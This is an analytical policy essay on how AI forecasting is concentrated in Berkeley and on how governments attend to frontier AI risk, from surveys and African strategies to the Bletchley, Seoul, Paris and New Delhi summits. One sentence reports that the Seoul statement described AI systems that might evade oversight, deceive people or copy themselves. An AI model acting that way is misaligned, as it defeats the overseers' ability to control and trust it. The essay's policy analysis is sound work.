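The AI Futures Project and METR are based in Berkeley, California, where AI Impacts also started. The Forecasting Research Institute is American too, and its research director, Ezra Karger, is also a senior economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The institute's panel includes 119 policy specialists. The organisations best represented among them include Brookings, RAND and Britain's GovAI, and a large majority are American. The panel also includes 1,400 members of the public, whom the institute weights to match the population of the United States. Some of the questions are about the United States, such as when self-driving cars will make 20% of American ride-hailing trips and how much of the country's electricity AI will use by 2040 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

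Surveys of AI researchers reach more nationalities. The first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, had respondents from 43 countries and was reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a study of researchers' immigration preferences, used a 2019 survey of 524 people in 27 countries, most of whom lived in North America or Western Europe. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about whether AI could have experiences, recorded where about 540 researchers came from and where they lived.

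| Respondents | Asia | Europe | North America | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, by place of first degree | 31% | 27% | 25% | Under 2%, with other small regions |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by origin | 49% | 33% | 15% | Under 1% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by residence | 18% | 33% | 45% | Under 1% |

Half the researchers in the newer survey came from Asia, but fewer than a fifth of those surveyed lived there. At least 165 of the 265 from Asia had moved to another region. Their answers are some evidence of how people who grew up in China or India see AI, but much weaker evidence of what people in Beijing or Delhi are discussing. Four of the researchers came from Africa and seven from South America.

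In 2016 Grace's team sent its survey to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning. Few African researchers were invited, because few had published at those conferences. The group of small regions that includes Africa made up 1.5% of those who answered and 1.3% of a sample of those who didn't, so a low response rate does not explain why few Africans took part. A computer scientist in Kampala who works on cassava disease and publishes in farming journals instead would not have been on the list.

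### The gap between Asia and North America

The 2016 survey is best known for a regional difference in forecasts. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with North American first degrees gave it the same chance within 74 years. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Grace and colleagues used the location of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for nationality, and many in the Asian group were already studying or working elsewhere.

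The difference remained after Grace's team controlled for seniority, citations, gender and the wording of the question. Respondents educated in North America gave estimates nearly three times as long as those educated in Asia.

But the gap almost disappeared on some of the more concrete questions. The Asian group expected AI to be able to drive trucks in 10.2 years and the North Americans in 10.6. For surgeons the two figures were 31 and 41 years, and for the automation of all labour they were 104 and 169. The Europeans gave the earliest forecast for automating the job of AI researcher, at 80 years, compared with the Asian group's 109. General enthusiasm for technology in Asia would not produce that pattern. The Asian and North American groups differed most about remote events, for which there was little evidence.

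*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, found that Asia-educated researchers gave a forecast 11 years earlier than that of all the others combined. This isn't directly comparable to the 44-year gap in 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone. The Europeans fell in between, so pooling everyone outside Asia would have produced a smaller gap then as well. Some of the narrowing is probably real. The Asian group's forecast in 2016 pointed to 2046, and by 2023 the forecast for all respondents was 2047, so the rest of the field had moved much closer to the Asian group's earlier date. AI Impacts' 2024 survey, covered in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, could show whether the groups have since moved closer still.

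Researchers educated in Asia don't seem less worried about AI. In 2023, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 10%, against 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. The higher figure may depend on the wording, because a separate question about the overall outcome produced the same median in every region, 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Asia-educated researchers were also a little more hopeful, giving a median of 15% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among those educated in North America.

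In 2016 the researchers with Chinese degrees expected human-level AI sooner than the Americans did. The concentration of forecasts in California therefore can't be explained by only Californians believing that human-level AI is near.

### The press and the public

Studies of what the public thinks about advanced AI often cover only the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute's weighted panel is one example, and all 753 members of the public in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* lived in North America.

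*Public Perception of AI* (2024) reports a broader survey, which the polling company Morning Consult conducted for the manufacturer 3M. It covered 1,000 adults in each of ten countries, including Brazil, China, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. None of the ten is in Africa, the Middle East, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The main questions on AI were about whether it would transform the world and whether it is a useful tool for solving problems, and a person can say yes to both without having heard of AGI.

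In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Many of these students will go on to run Chinese ministries and laboratories, so their views are disproportionately important, but they don't represent the Chinese public. Agreeing also doesn't imply any view about when AGI will arrive, since someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who has never thought about it could both agree.

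Claims that the press or the public in the Global South ignores the forecasts need evidence specific to those forecasts. To compare newspapers, researchers would need to count articles in several languages about particular forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, separately from the much larger number about new chatbots and cheating in schools. Polls would likewise need to distinguish worry about the forecasts from other worries about AI. If a pollster asks only whether people are worried about AI, a Filipino call-centre worker may say yes because of her job and a German because of his privacy.

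### What African governments say

Iluobe and Selvan have done the closest reading of what African governments say about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten states and the African Union. They also collected AI strategies from the African Union and thirteen countries, according to their method section and table, though their introduction mentions twelve countries. They read each document in full and rated its tone, how much it stressed development and how much it dealt with safety. They also rated how specific the strategies were about institutions and enforcement.

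All thirteen national strategies and the African Union's got a "high" rating for development. Nigeria links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. The safety ratings vary much more.

| Safety rating of the strategy | Governments, with the rating of their speeches and statements in brackets |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco (high), Nigeria (medium) |
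| Medium-high | Kenya (medium-high), Ghana (medium), Rwanda (medium), Ethiopia (low), African Union (medium-high) |
| Medium | South Africa (medium-high) |
| Low | Zambia (low), Côte d'Ivoire (low), Senegal, Egypt, Benin, Mauritania |

Brackets are missing where the study covered only the strategy. Uganda, which appears only in the speeches, got a low rating.

Politicians' speeches tend to cover safety less than national AI strategies do. In four of the nine countries with both ratings, the speeches score lower than the strategy, and they score higher only in South Africa. The difference is largest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." A long strategy document can easily include a chapter on risk, while a minister giving a ten-minute speech has to choose which topics to cover.

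When these governments do discuss safety, they mostly mean immediate risks involving disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about longer-term structural risks, and they write in their conclusion that existing policies seemingly give these no attention.

Iluobe and Selvan's own evidence doesn't quite support the stronger wording. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which closely resemble the dependence and concentrated power that they define as structural. They also say that Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. Their finding is most convincing for loss of control, the risk closest to the forecasts.

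The study covers only 35 documents from eleven governments over about four years, or roughly three for each government, so a single cautious speech could change a rating. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and translation problems. The ratings are their own judgements, and they don't describe any check on whether another reader would have agreed. They also didn't rate any government outside Africa, so the study can't show that African governments pay less attention to structural risks than others do. Yi Zeng's index, after all, found no strategy for existential risks in any country. On the other hand, most African states have no AI strategy, so the study describes the governments most interested in AI.

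### Asia, the Gulf and Latin America

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) covers more regions but looks less directly at risk. Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, sort governments into four types, and the countries they classify include Singapore but not China. They first use data on computing infrastructure, research, investment, skilled people and institutions to judge what a government can do, then use its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships to judge what it wants.

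| Type | Capability | What the government puts first | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Growth and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexible rules worked out with its neighbours | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Its own infrastructure and standards | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
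| External-embedding | Weak | Rules borrowed from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body | Pacific and Caribbean island states |

No type has "high" capability, because Cai and Guan think that almost no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in every area. They sort countries into types rather than rank them because a ranking would suggest that every country has the same goal. Their advice that developing countries need computing power and skills more than representation in international discussions is close to what the Chinese government offers those countries.

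The typology confirms that most African governments put development first, but shows that this is not true of the whole Global South. None of its categories concerns when advanced AI might arrive. Cai and Guan use "safety" mainly to mean European-style rules on risk classes, human rights and personal data, and they say that the more capable developing countries rarely put it first. A Caribbean government that copied the EU's AI Act would count as oriented towards safety even if nobody in it had seen a forecast. A Gulf government that pays for a national computing centre might firmly believe that AGI is near, or might just want to attract business. The types are also too broad to predict interest in frontier AI, since Singapore, which has an AI safety institute, is in the same type as Indonesia and Malaysia.

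### From five delegations to 128

Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, chaired the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. He said that 128 delegations raised AI there, compared with only five in 2022. The 2022 debate took place about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the low figure is unsurprising. The Reuters report in The Straits Times gives no method for the count, but anyone can check it by searching the speeches, which the UN publishes.

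If Rahman is right, AI is no longer a subject for only a small group of governments. In the UN advisory body's 2024 count, 75 member states had joined at least one initiative. Even if all 75 spoke about AI in 2026, at least 53 of the 128 delegations that did so must have come from elsewhere. A few of those may represent non-members such as the European Union or the Holy See, but that still leaves around 50 governments that spoke about AI in 2026 after joining no initiative by 2024.

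A speech can mention AI without discussing forecasts. One sentence on AI in a president's speech about debt adds as much to the total as ten minutes on loss of control. Rahman said that many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. A government can ask these questions without having a view on forecasts for 2030. Reuters also cites several recent safety breaches as a reason for the concern, so breaches may have prompted more of the mentions than forecasts did.

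### Uneven awareness in Europe

European governments also differ among themselves. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and examine whether European governments would anticipate it.

Britain is better equipped to follow AI forecasts than the European Union, France or Germany. Its AI Security Institute started with £100 million and now has a team that studies where AI is heading and briefs senior officials. An informed estimate is that the institute and its parent department have at least 300 people working on this and on AI policy. The European Union's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half as much, and has no mandate for defence or national security. France assembled its institute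 from existing bodies, and critics say it lacks a stable budget. Germany has AI units in several ministries but no institute, and it isn't part of the international network of such institutes. Many of Germany's best AI scientists work in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes.

Negele and colleagues compare money, staff and legal powers, which measure how well a government could follow AI but not how interested its leaders are. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. "Approach human reasoning" is much vaguer than any of the forecasters' definitions, but the head of the Commission had short timelines in mind while her AI Office had less money than its British counterpart.

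Negele and colleagues want the Commission to order a report on preparing for AGI, and evidence that Europe knows too little helps their case. But the differences among Britain, France and Germany are clear from their budgets and institutions alone. Germany is a rich Western country and a G7 member, yet it has not set up the kind of institute that Singapore has.

### Laboratories, money and acquaintances

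Singapore, Japan and China help test explanations for why attention is so uneven. All three show an interest in AI safety, Singapore and Japan through their institutes and China through its research papers, but only China has companies at the frontier. This interest doesn't prove that officials in the three countries read forecasts that give dates, so it is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them.

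The location of frontier AI companies seems to explain who writes the forecasts better than it explains which governments take an interest. Employees talk to their neighbours, and some, like Kokotajlo at OpenAI, resign and write about what they saw. If attention follows the companies, it should be high in the United States, Britain (where Google DeepMind has its headquarters) and China, and low almost everywhere else. This fits the forecasting groups in Berkeley well. It also fits the order within Europe, since the EU's leading developer, Mistral, is French and Germany has no equal to it, though three countries are too few to test the explanation well. China fits only partly, because it has the laboratories but has not become the other main source of dated public forecasts, and Singapore and Japan don't fit at all.

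Funding may explain some of the concentration that location does not. Forecasting needs people with time to spare, and few governments or businesses will pay for a survey about the 2040s. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in San Francisco, supported the 2016 survey and funded the one in 2023. The people involved also know one another. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier study with Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges his help. An equally able forecaster in Jakarta might never meet anyone who could pay for her work. That would explain why groups at Oxford, at Yale and in California ran the surveys, even though researchers with Chinese degrees expected human-level AI decades sooner than those with American degrees.

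If money and personal contacts matter this much, attention should appear wherever they reach, even in poor countries, and there is some sign of this in Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* received public funding from Canada and Britain. Iluobe and Selvan thank people they met at a 2026 London conference on effective altruism, a movement whose members have put a lot of money into AI safety. These links suggest that work on advanced AI can depend on connections abroad when there is little money for it at home, though the concerns are still the researchers' own. The governments of Singapore, Japan and China can pay for their own experts, so private funding explains the attention of independent researchers better than it explains the attention of those three states.

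### Whether English matters

Most of the well-known forecasts first appear in English. If language is a barrier, countries that use English in government should pay more attention to them, and Iluobe and Selvan's ratings of thirteen countries allow a rough check. English is an official language in six of the thirteen: Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa and Zambia. Among these six, only Zambia's strategy has a low safety rating. Five of the other seven countries have low ratings, all except Ethiopia and Morocco.

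That is a striking split for such a small sample. If language made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in favour of English would occur by chance about 8% of the time. However, the ratings cover safety in general and mostly reflect privacy and disinformation. Language could also have affected the ratings themselves, if the two authors understood more of the English strategies than of the French or Arabic ones. Countries that share a language also often share a legal tradition and foreign advisers.

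Singapore, which governs in English, fits the explanation that language affects which governments pay attention to the forecasts. Japan and China don't fit it, but both have many officials and researchers who can read or translate English. Language may matter most in a ministry where two people cover all of technology policy and neither has time to work through a 70-page scenario in English.

Language also affects the evidence. Negele and colleagues limited their main review to publications in English, as many Western researchers do. Such a review could easily miss a lively debate about AGI in Japanese or Arabic, and readers would then underestimate how much people in those regions discuss it.

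### Development and lobbying

According to the luxury-good argument, attention to the forecasts rises with national wealth. Singapore and Japan fit this pattern, but Germany and China fit it less well. China puts development at the centre of its AI diplomacy and still produces a great deal of safety research.

All thirteen African strategies score "high" on development, so an emphasis on development can't by itself explain why Nigeria's scores high on safety and Benin's scores low. It might explain why they all cover structural risks so little, but only if governments that feel less pressure to develop cover those risks more.

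Iluobe and Selvan offer a more practical reason for that silence. Deepfakes have victims, often politicians, and officials can use electoral or privacy law to begin responding. Nobody can yet point to a victim of misaligned superintelligence, and no ministry has a department for it. Officials in Tokyo face the same problem as officials in Accra, so this helps explain why governments nearly everywhere give loss of control little attention, which fits Zeng's index. It doesn't explain why some regions give it less than others.

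The effect of company lobbying is harder to assess. Iluobe and Selvan claim that companies shape governments' priorities, relying on research by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh. But debate over the forecasts is unusually prominent in Washington and Brussels, where the companies put so much effort into lobbying. If lobbying simply pushed AI risk off the agenda, officials there should be among those who hear least about it.

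The explanation could still hold if companies say different things in different places. The same firm might tell American senators that AGI is close and that China must not get there first, and tell ministers in Lusaka about chatbots for schools. Comparing one company's submissions and presentations in several capitals would test this. Lobbying by American companies can't explain much about China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models. OpenAI has offices in Singapore and Tokyo, and both governments have kept their safety institutes, so a company's presence doesn't necessarily make officials lose interest in AI safety.

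### Forecasts about two capitals

Readers may also lose interest in forecasts that don't cover their own countries. A planner in Dhaka could read all of *AI 2027*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about American taxis, without finding a number to use. This explanation would lead us to expect interest from China, one of the two main countries in *AI 2027*. It doesn't explain the interest in Singapore and Japan, which perhaps have enough specialists to work out what a forecast about American companies means for a port or a car industry.

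The focus on the United States probably reinforces itself. Forecasters write about the country because most of the companies, data and readers are there, and their work then attracts more American readers and funders.

This explanation would be the easiest of the six to test by experiment. Researchers could ask a panel of forecasters when foreign companies will cancel half their call-centre contracts in Nairobi, or when an AI system will pass Bangladesh's medical licensing exam in Bengali. A finance or health ministry could use such forecasts in its planning. If officials ignored these too, the reason would have to be something other than the subject matter, and researchers could then check how many officials have time to read forecasts.

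## Whether governments are kept out, and what a seat has changed

Officials who have never read *AI 2027* can still hear about frontier risk at summits or UN meetings if their governments have a place there. The number of countries signing AI summit declarations roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, but frontier risk almost disappeared from the declarations over the same period.

### Three summits in rich countries

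Britain chose the guests for the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said a small venue and a tight focus would limit attendance to about 100 people. The Atlantic Council puts the final number at more than 150. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 foreign governments that had confirmed their attendance by the day before the summit, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa but only Brazil from Latin America. Of the 46 organisations it lists under academia and civil society, only two seem to come from Africa or Latin America: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and Argentina's National University of Córdoba.

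Britain also chose the summit's subject. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems and gave problems of human control as one possible cause. It also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the 28 signatories represented most of the world's people. That was true largely because China and India had signed, and about 165 governments were not among the signatories.

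South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit of May 2024 in two parts. Leaders of the G7, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union met by video. Ministers from a wider group met the next day, and 27 countries and the European Union signed their statement. The statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration on loss of control, describing systems that might evade human oversight, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed it, but only the leaders' group approved the plan for AI safety institutes to work together.

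*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that France and India chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, which had over 1,000 participants. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about catastrophic risk. Britain and the United States refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government wanted more on national security and more practical detail on global governance, while Vice President Vance complained in his speech of "hand-wringing about safety", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

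### Who got into the technical work

The plan from Seoul became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. None was from Latin America or the Middle East. According to Digital Watch, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, calls his country the only member from the Global South, although some writers would also count Singapore.

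Kenya's seat may have helped get Kiswahili included when members of the network tested two AI models in ten languages in 2025. But the ten also included Telugu and Farsi, and neither India nor Iran was a founding member, so Kiswahili might have been tested anyway.

The other main technical project is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel. The 30 were the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand, so a guest list drawn up for a small venue largely determined the membership of a continuing body. Africa and Latin America each had three of the 30 national nominees. Panel members could comment on drafts, but Bengio's writers decided what went in.

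### New Delhi as the main test

In February 2026 India became the first Global South government to host the summit. It opened the event to the public, and Alanoca and Okolo give a total of 600,000 recorded participants, twice the figure Brookings reports. Very few of them were negotiating, so the signatures on the summit's declaration are a better measure of which governments took part. The copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, the European Union and IFAD, a UN fund for farming.

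| Region | Signed at Bletchley | Signed at New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 12 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 22 |
| Europe | 9 | 36 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 10 |
| Middle East | 4 | 5 |
| Canada and the United States | 2 | 2 |

This count places Egypt and Morocco in Africa and Turkey in the Middle East. Europe gained the most signatures, and its share of the signatory countries rose from 32% to 41%, while Africa's rose from 11% to 14%. Part of Europe's increase is nominal, because the European Union had already signed at Bletchley. Africa's increase is small but real, since at least eight of its 12 signatories had joined none of the initiatives behind the UN's figure of 118 excluded countries. Nigeria and Turkey signed at Bletchley but are not on the New Delhi list. NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports that a few countries signed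 later, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91 countries and organisations.

Lillian Nalwoga, of the African technology policy group CIPESA, thinks the summit failed Africa. She counts two African heads of state there, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from only four other African countries: Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo. She writes that African researchers, campaigners and business leaders were largely sidelined. She attributes the low number of African signatures, 11 by her count, to poor consultation or an agenda that did not match African priorities. The second explanation is hard to believe, because the declaration is almost entirely about access, skills and economic growth, which African governments put first in their own strategies. Poor consultation is more plausible, as is the cost of sending a delegation.

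The New Delhi Declaration does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm or loss of control. In the closest passage, the signatories agreed that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" was still important, and they recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry. But people discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", according to Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

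Delegates had heard the forecasts, too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the summit that AGI could arrive within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Governments signed a text that addressed neither claim. They may have disbelieved the forecasts, since both men run companies that profit from excitement about AI, or they may have had no chance to respond.

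The drafting history supports the second possibility. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. Its paragraph on security is identical to the final one, and the rest differs only in small corrections. By the time ministers arrived in New Delhi, it was probably too late to add a sentence on loss of control or on help with computing power. Governments that took part in the preparatory working groups had more say. Rwanda co-chaired the group on skills, so it had a better chance to shape the result than most countries that sent a president.

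### The promise on languages

India got two voluntary commitments from leading AI developers at the New Delhi summit: to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in neglected languages and cultures. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's AI programme, told a side event that his team had led the negotiations. India therefore had a voice, but its influence is harder to show, because companies want Indian customers and would have a reason to improve how their systems handle Hindi even without a summit.

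The Tribune's *India’s AI ambition faces structural limits* notes that none of the platforms set up by the declaration requires reporting or verification, and that no institution is clearly responsible for carrying them out. The commitments are separate from the declaration but also voluntary, and Perrigo points out that they do not explicitly mention the work on risk at earlier summits.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began at the same summit, might do some of the checking. Its founders are India's Digital Futures Lab, a research centre at the engineering university IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, Brazil's ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. They planned five projects for the first year:

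- tests of AI models in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools used by doctors

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a failure such tests could catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot might miss an emergency. The project on government purchasing could matter most, because a health ministry that refuses to buy an untested system gives its supplier a reason to test it. None of the five projects is about loss of control, which these groups would struggle to study without access to unreleased models.

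Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a side event on frontier risk with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister, compared AI with the Airbus A380. Researchers had to measure the turbulence the plane left under different conditions before regulators could decide how far behind it other aircraft should fly. She wanted better testing tools for AI and planned a second edition of Singapore's list of safety research priorities. Gobind Singh Deo, the Malaysian minister, described a safety network that his country had set up for Southeast Asia in 2025, which he wanted to outlast the governments that created it. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said that developers should occasionally slow down or pause. The people most interested in frontier risk could talk freely at such events, but no government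 had to agree to anything.

### A place for every government

The UN process is open to every member state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, so governments have no seats on it. No more than two experts may come from any country, and one of the two chairs must come from a developing country. A ministry in Lima may still find it easier to trust a review that Latin American scientists helped to write.

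The panel's preliminary report informed the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) lists the report's main concerns as deepfakes and child abuse images, bias, the environmental cost of data centres, and the lack of reliable ways to evaluate AI agents that act on their own. The last concern is directly relevant to loss of control. The panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument around the world, mostly voluntary and concentrated in companies.

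Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attended the two-day Dialogue in Geneva. It produced a proposal to link existing initiatives so that countries could compare their rules and share incident reports. Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, was able to suggest a minimum version by 2027, with common terms, similar categories of risk and tests in several languages. But Chatham House doubts that the process can constrain the United States or China, and the meeting did not require any developer to change its practices.

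The New Delhi declaration does not mention either UN body, which DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls striking. A small foreign ministry has to follow both the UN bodies and the summit series, which moves to Geneva in 2027 with Switzerland as host.

The Security Council has far fewer members. When Wagner spoke there in September 2026 about countries that merely use other people's technology, the Democratic Republic of the Congo was one of its ten elected members. The Congo could raise the subject and vote, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. Its two-year term therefore gives it more of a voice than almost any other African government has, but very little power over the countries where companies build frontier AI.

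### Whether the wider table pushed frontier risk aside

The arrival of new participants may explain only part of why frontier risk faded from the summits. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) attributes the New Delhi text's broad, generic wording to the need to persuade 89 parties to agree. But the 28 countries at Bletchley were also a mixed group, and Brazil, China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia all accepted the word "catastrophic". Frontier risk had also already faded by the Paris summit, which was held in a rich European country with an AI industry to promote.

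The hosts' priorities explain more of the change. Britain wanted to talk about danger, while France and India wanted investment, and India's technology minister said he expected over $200 billion of it within two years. The American government had changed too. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States nevertheless signed there after refusing in Paris, which Brookings takes as a sign that it may accept voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute gave Dawn a harsher explanation, saying the signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". If India softened its text to get Washington's signature, frontier risk might have dropped out even if only 28 countries had attended.

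Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) welcomes the summit's challenge to the narrow agendas of earlier summits and its treatment of AI as a path to development. This approval seems right on languages and access to computing power. The Bletchley declaration gave developing countries little more than a clause, while the New Delhi summit got a promise about languages from the companies.

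Dropping loss of control did not correct anything, though, because a declaration has room for more than one risk. A ministry with three AI specialists may have to choose, but the Bletchley signatories covered both subjects in a few pages. Demands from the Global South did not replace loss of control either. CircleID's *AI*, an essay on what the summit meant for Brazil, criticises the New Delhi text for not mentioning developing countries, technology transfer or the market power of large companies. The Bletchley Declaration at least mentions developing countries. The New Delhi text leaves out the most contentious concerns of both camps, which looks more like a compromise to secure wide agreement than a victory for the Global South.

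The practical loss is smaller than the change in wording suggests, because work on frontier risk continues in the safety institutes and in Bengio's report. But most governments are not in the network of institutes, and the summits were their main place to discuss loss of control with the countries and companies responsible for that risk.

### Three reasons for an empty chair

Some governments were not invited. Bletchley had about 100 places, so Britain could not have invited many more countries than came. The absent countries included Egypt, Iran and Qatar in the Middle East and North Africa, and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Latin America. The published list shows only who accepted, so a few of them may have declined, though Mexico probably didn't, since it signed the ministers' statement in Seoul six months later. Even an invitation has limits, as the AI Now Institute reports that the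 summits have consistently kept their second day for private talks between governments and companies, with hardly any campaigners present.

Other governments can't afford to attend, or have nobody to send. Nalwoga says that African countries lack the money to take part regularly and that their governments, companies and campaigners coordinate poorly. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, four students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, write in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* that Latin America also lacks a common framework on AI like the one the African Union gives its members, so each government must work out its own position with scarce staff and money. Malaysia's network is one way for smaller countries to share that work.

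Dates can also keep people away. At the New Delhi summit, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that it coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The timing was difficult for delegates from the Middle East, but EnterpriseAM lists Egypt, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. China also signed, although Perrigo describes it as all but absent from the summit. Alanoca and Okolo warn that visas and Geneva hotel prices will keep some people out in 2027.

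A third group of governments could take part but would rather not. Argentina belongs to the G20 and had helped to negotiate Europe's AI convention, so it had diplomats who knew the subject. In September 2024 its government dissociated itself from the UN's Pact for the Future, which included the plans for the scientific panel and the Dialogue. President Javier Milei objected to the UN's whole agenda and was keen to attract AI companies, so his government was rejecting the forum more than the technology. The Gulf states of Kuwait and Qatar are missing from the first New Delhi list of signatories. A lack of money can't explain their absence, but nobody seems to have recorded the reason.

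These reasons call for different remedies. An invitation would have been enough for Mexico in 2023, and a travel fund might help Malawi, but neither would have changed Milei's mind. The experts surveyed by Ebner and colleagues named low political priority, missing legal powers and a lack of technical knowledge among the main barriers to preparing for catastrophic AI risks. Many governments therefore probably have more than one reason to stay away, and some would probably send nobody even if a donor paid.

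### How island states got 1.5°C into a treaty

Weak governments have changed an international text before. The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, wanted countries to limit global warming to 1.5°C because anything more would put some of its members under water. Larger economies preferred 2°C. At Copenhagen in 2009, the islands got only a promise to consider the lower figure later. A year later, governments agreed to review the 2°C goal, and from 2013 to 2015 scientists answered negotiators' questions about the effects of each level of warming. The review concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit.

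At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together a coalition of rich and poor countries that supported a stronger agreement. The final treaty commits governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C. Many countries that had resisted the 1.5°C figure in Copenhagen accepted it in Paris.

The islands had a lot of help. Climate Analytics, a research group in Germany, modelled the effects of different limits and advised their negotiators during the talks, with German government funding. Lawyers in London had helped the islands draft proposals since the early 1990s. This help meant a delegation of three could arrive with its own numbers and wording. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI could play a similar role for AI, but it would need people who can turn test results into treaty language.

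The comparison with AI fails in several places. UN climate conferences, like the World Trade Organization, decide by consensus, so about 40 island states could hold up an agreement, whereas no government needs Malawi's consent to release a new AI model. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that because frontier AI is built almost entirely in the United States and China, nothing forces the two countries to have a global conversation.

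Climate negotiators also had a measurable quantity to argue about, the rise in temperature, and the main scientific panel on climate had been reporting since 1990. Governments have no agreed measure of how close an AI system is to escaping control, and the UN's panel on AI has only just begun. Another difference is that the islands wanted a stricter limit, whereas many poorer governments want more AI, sooner.

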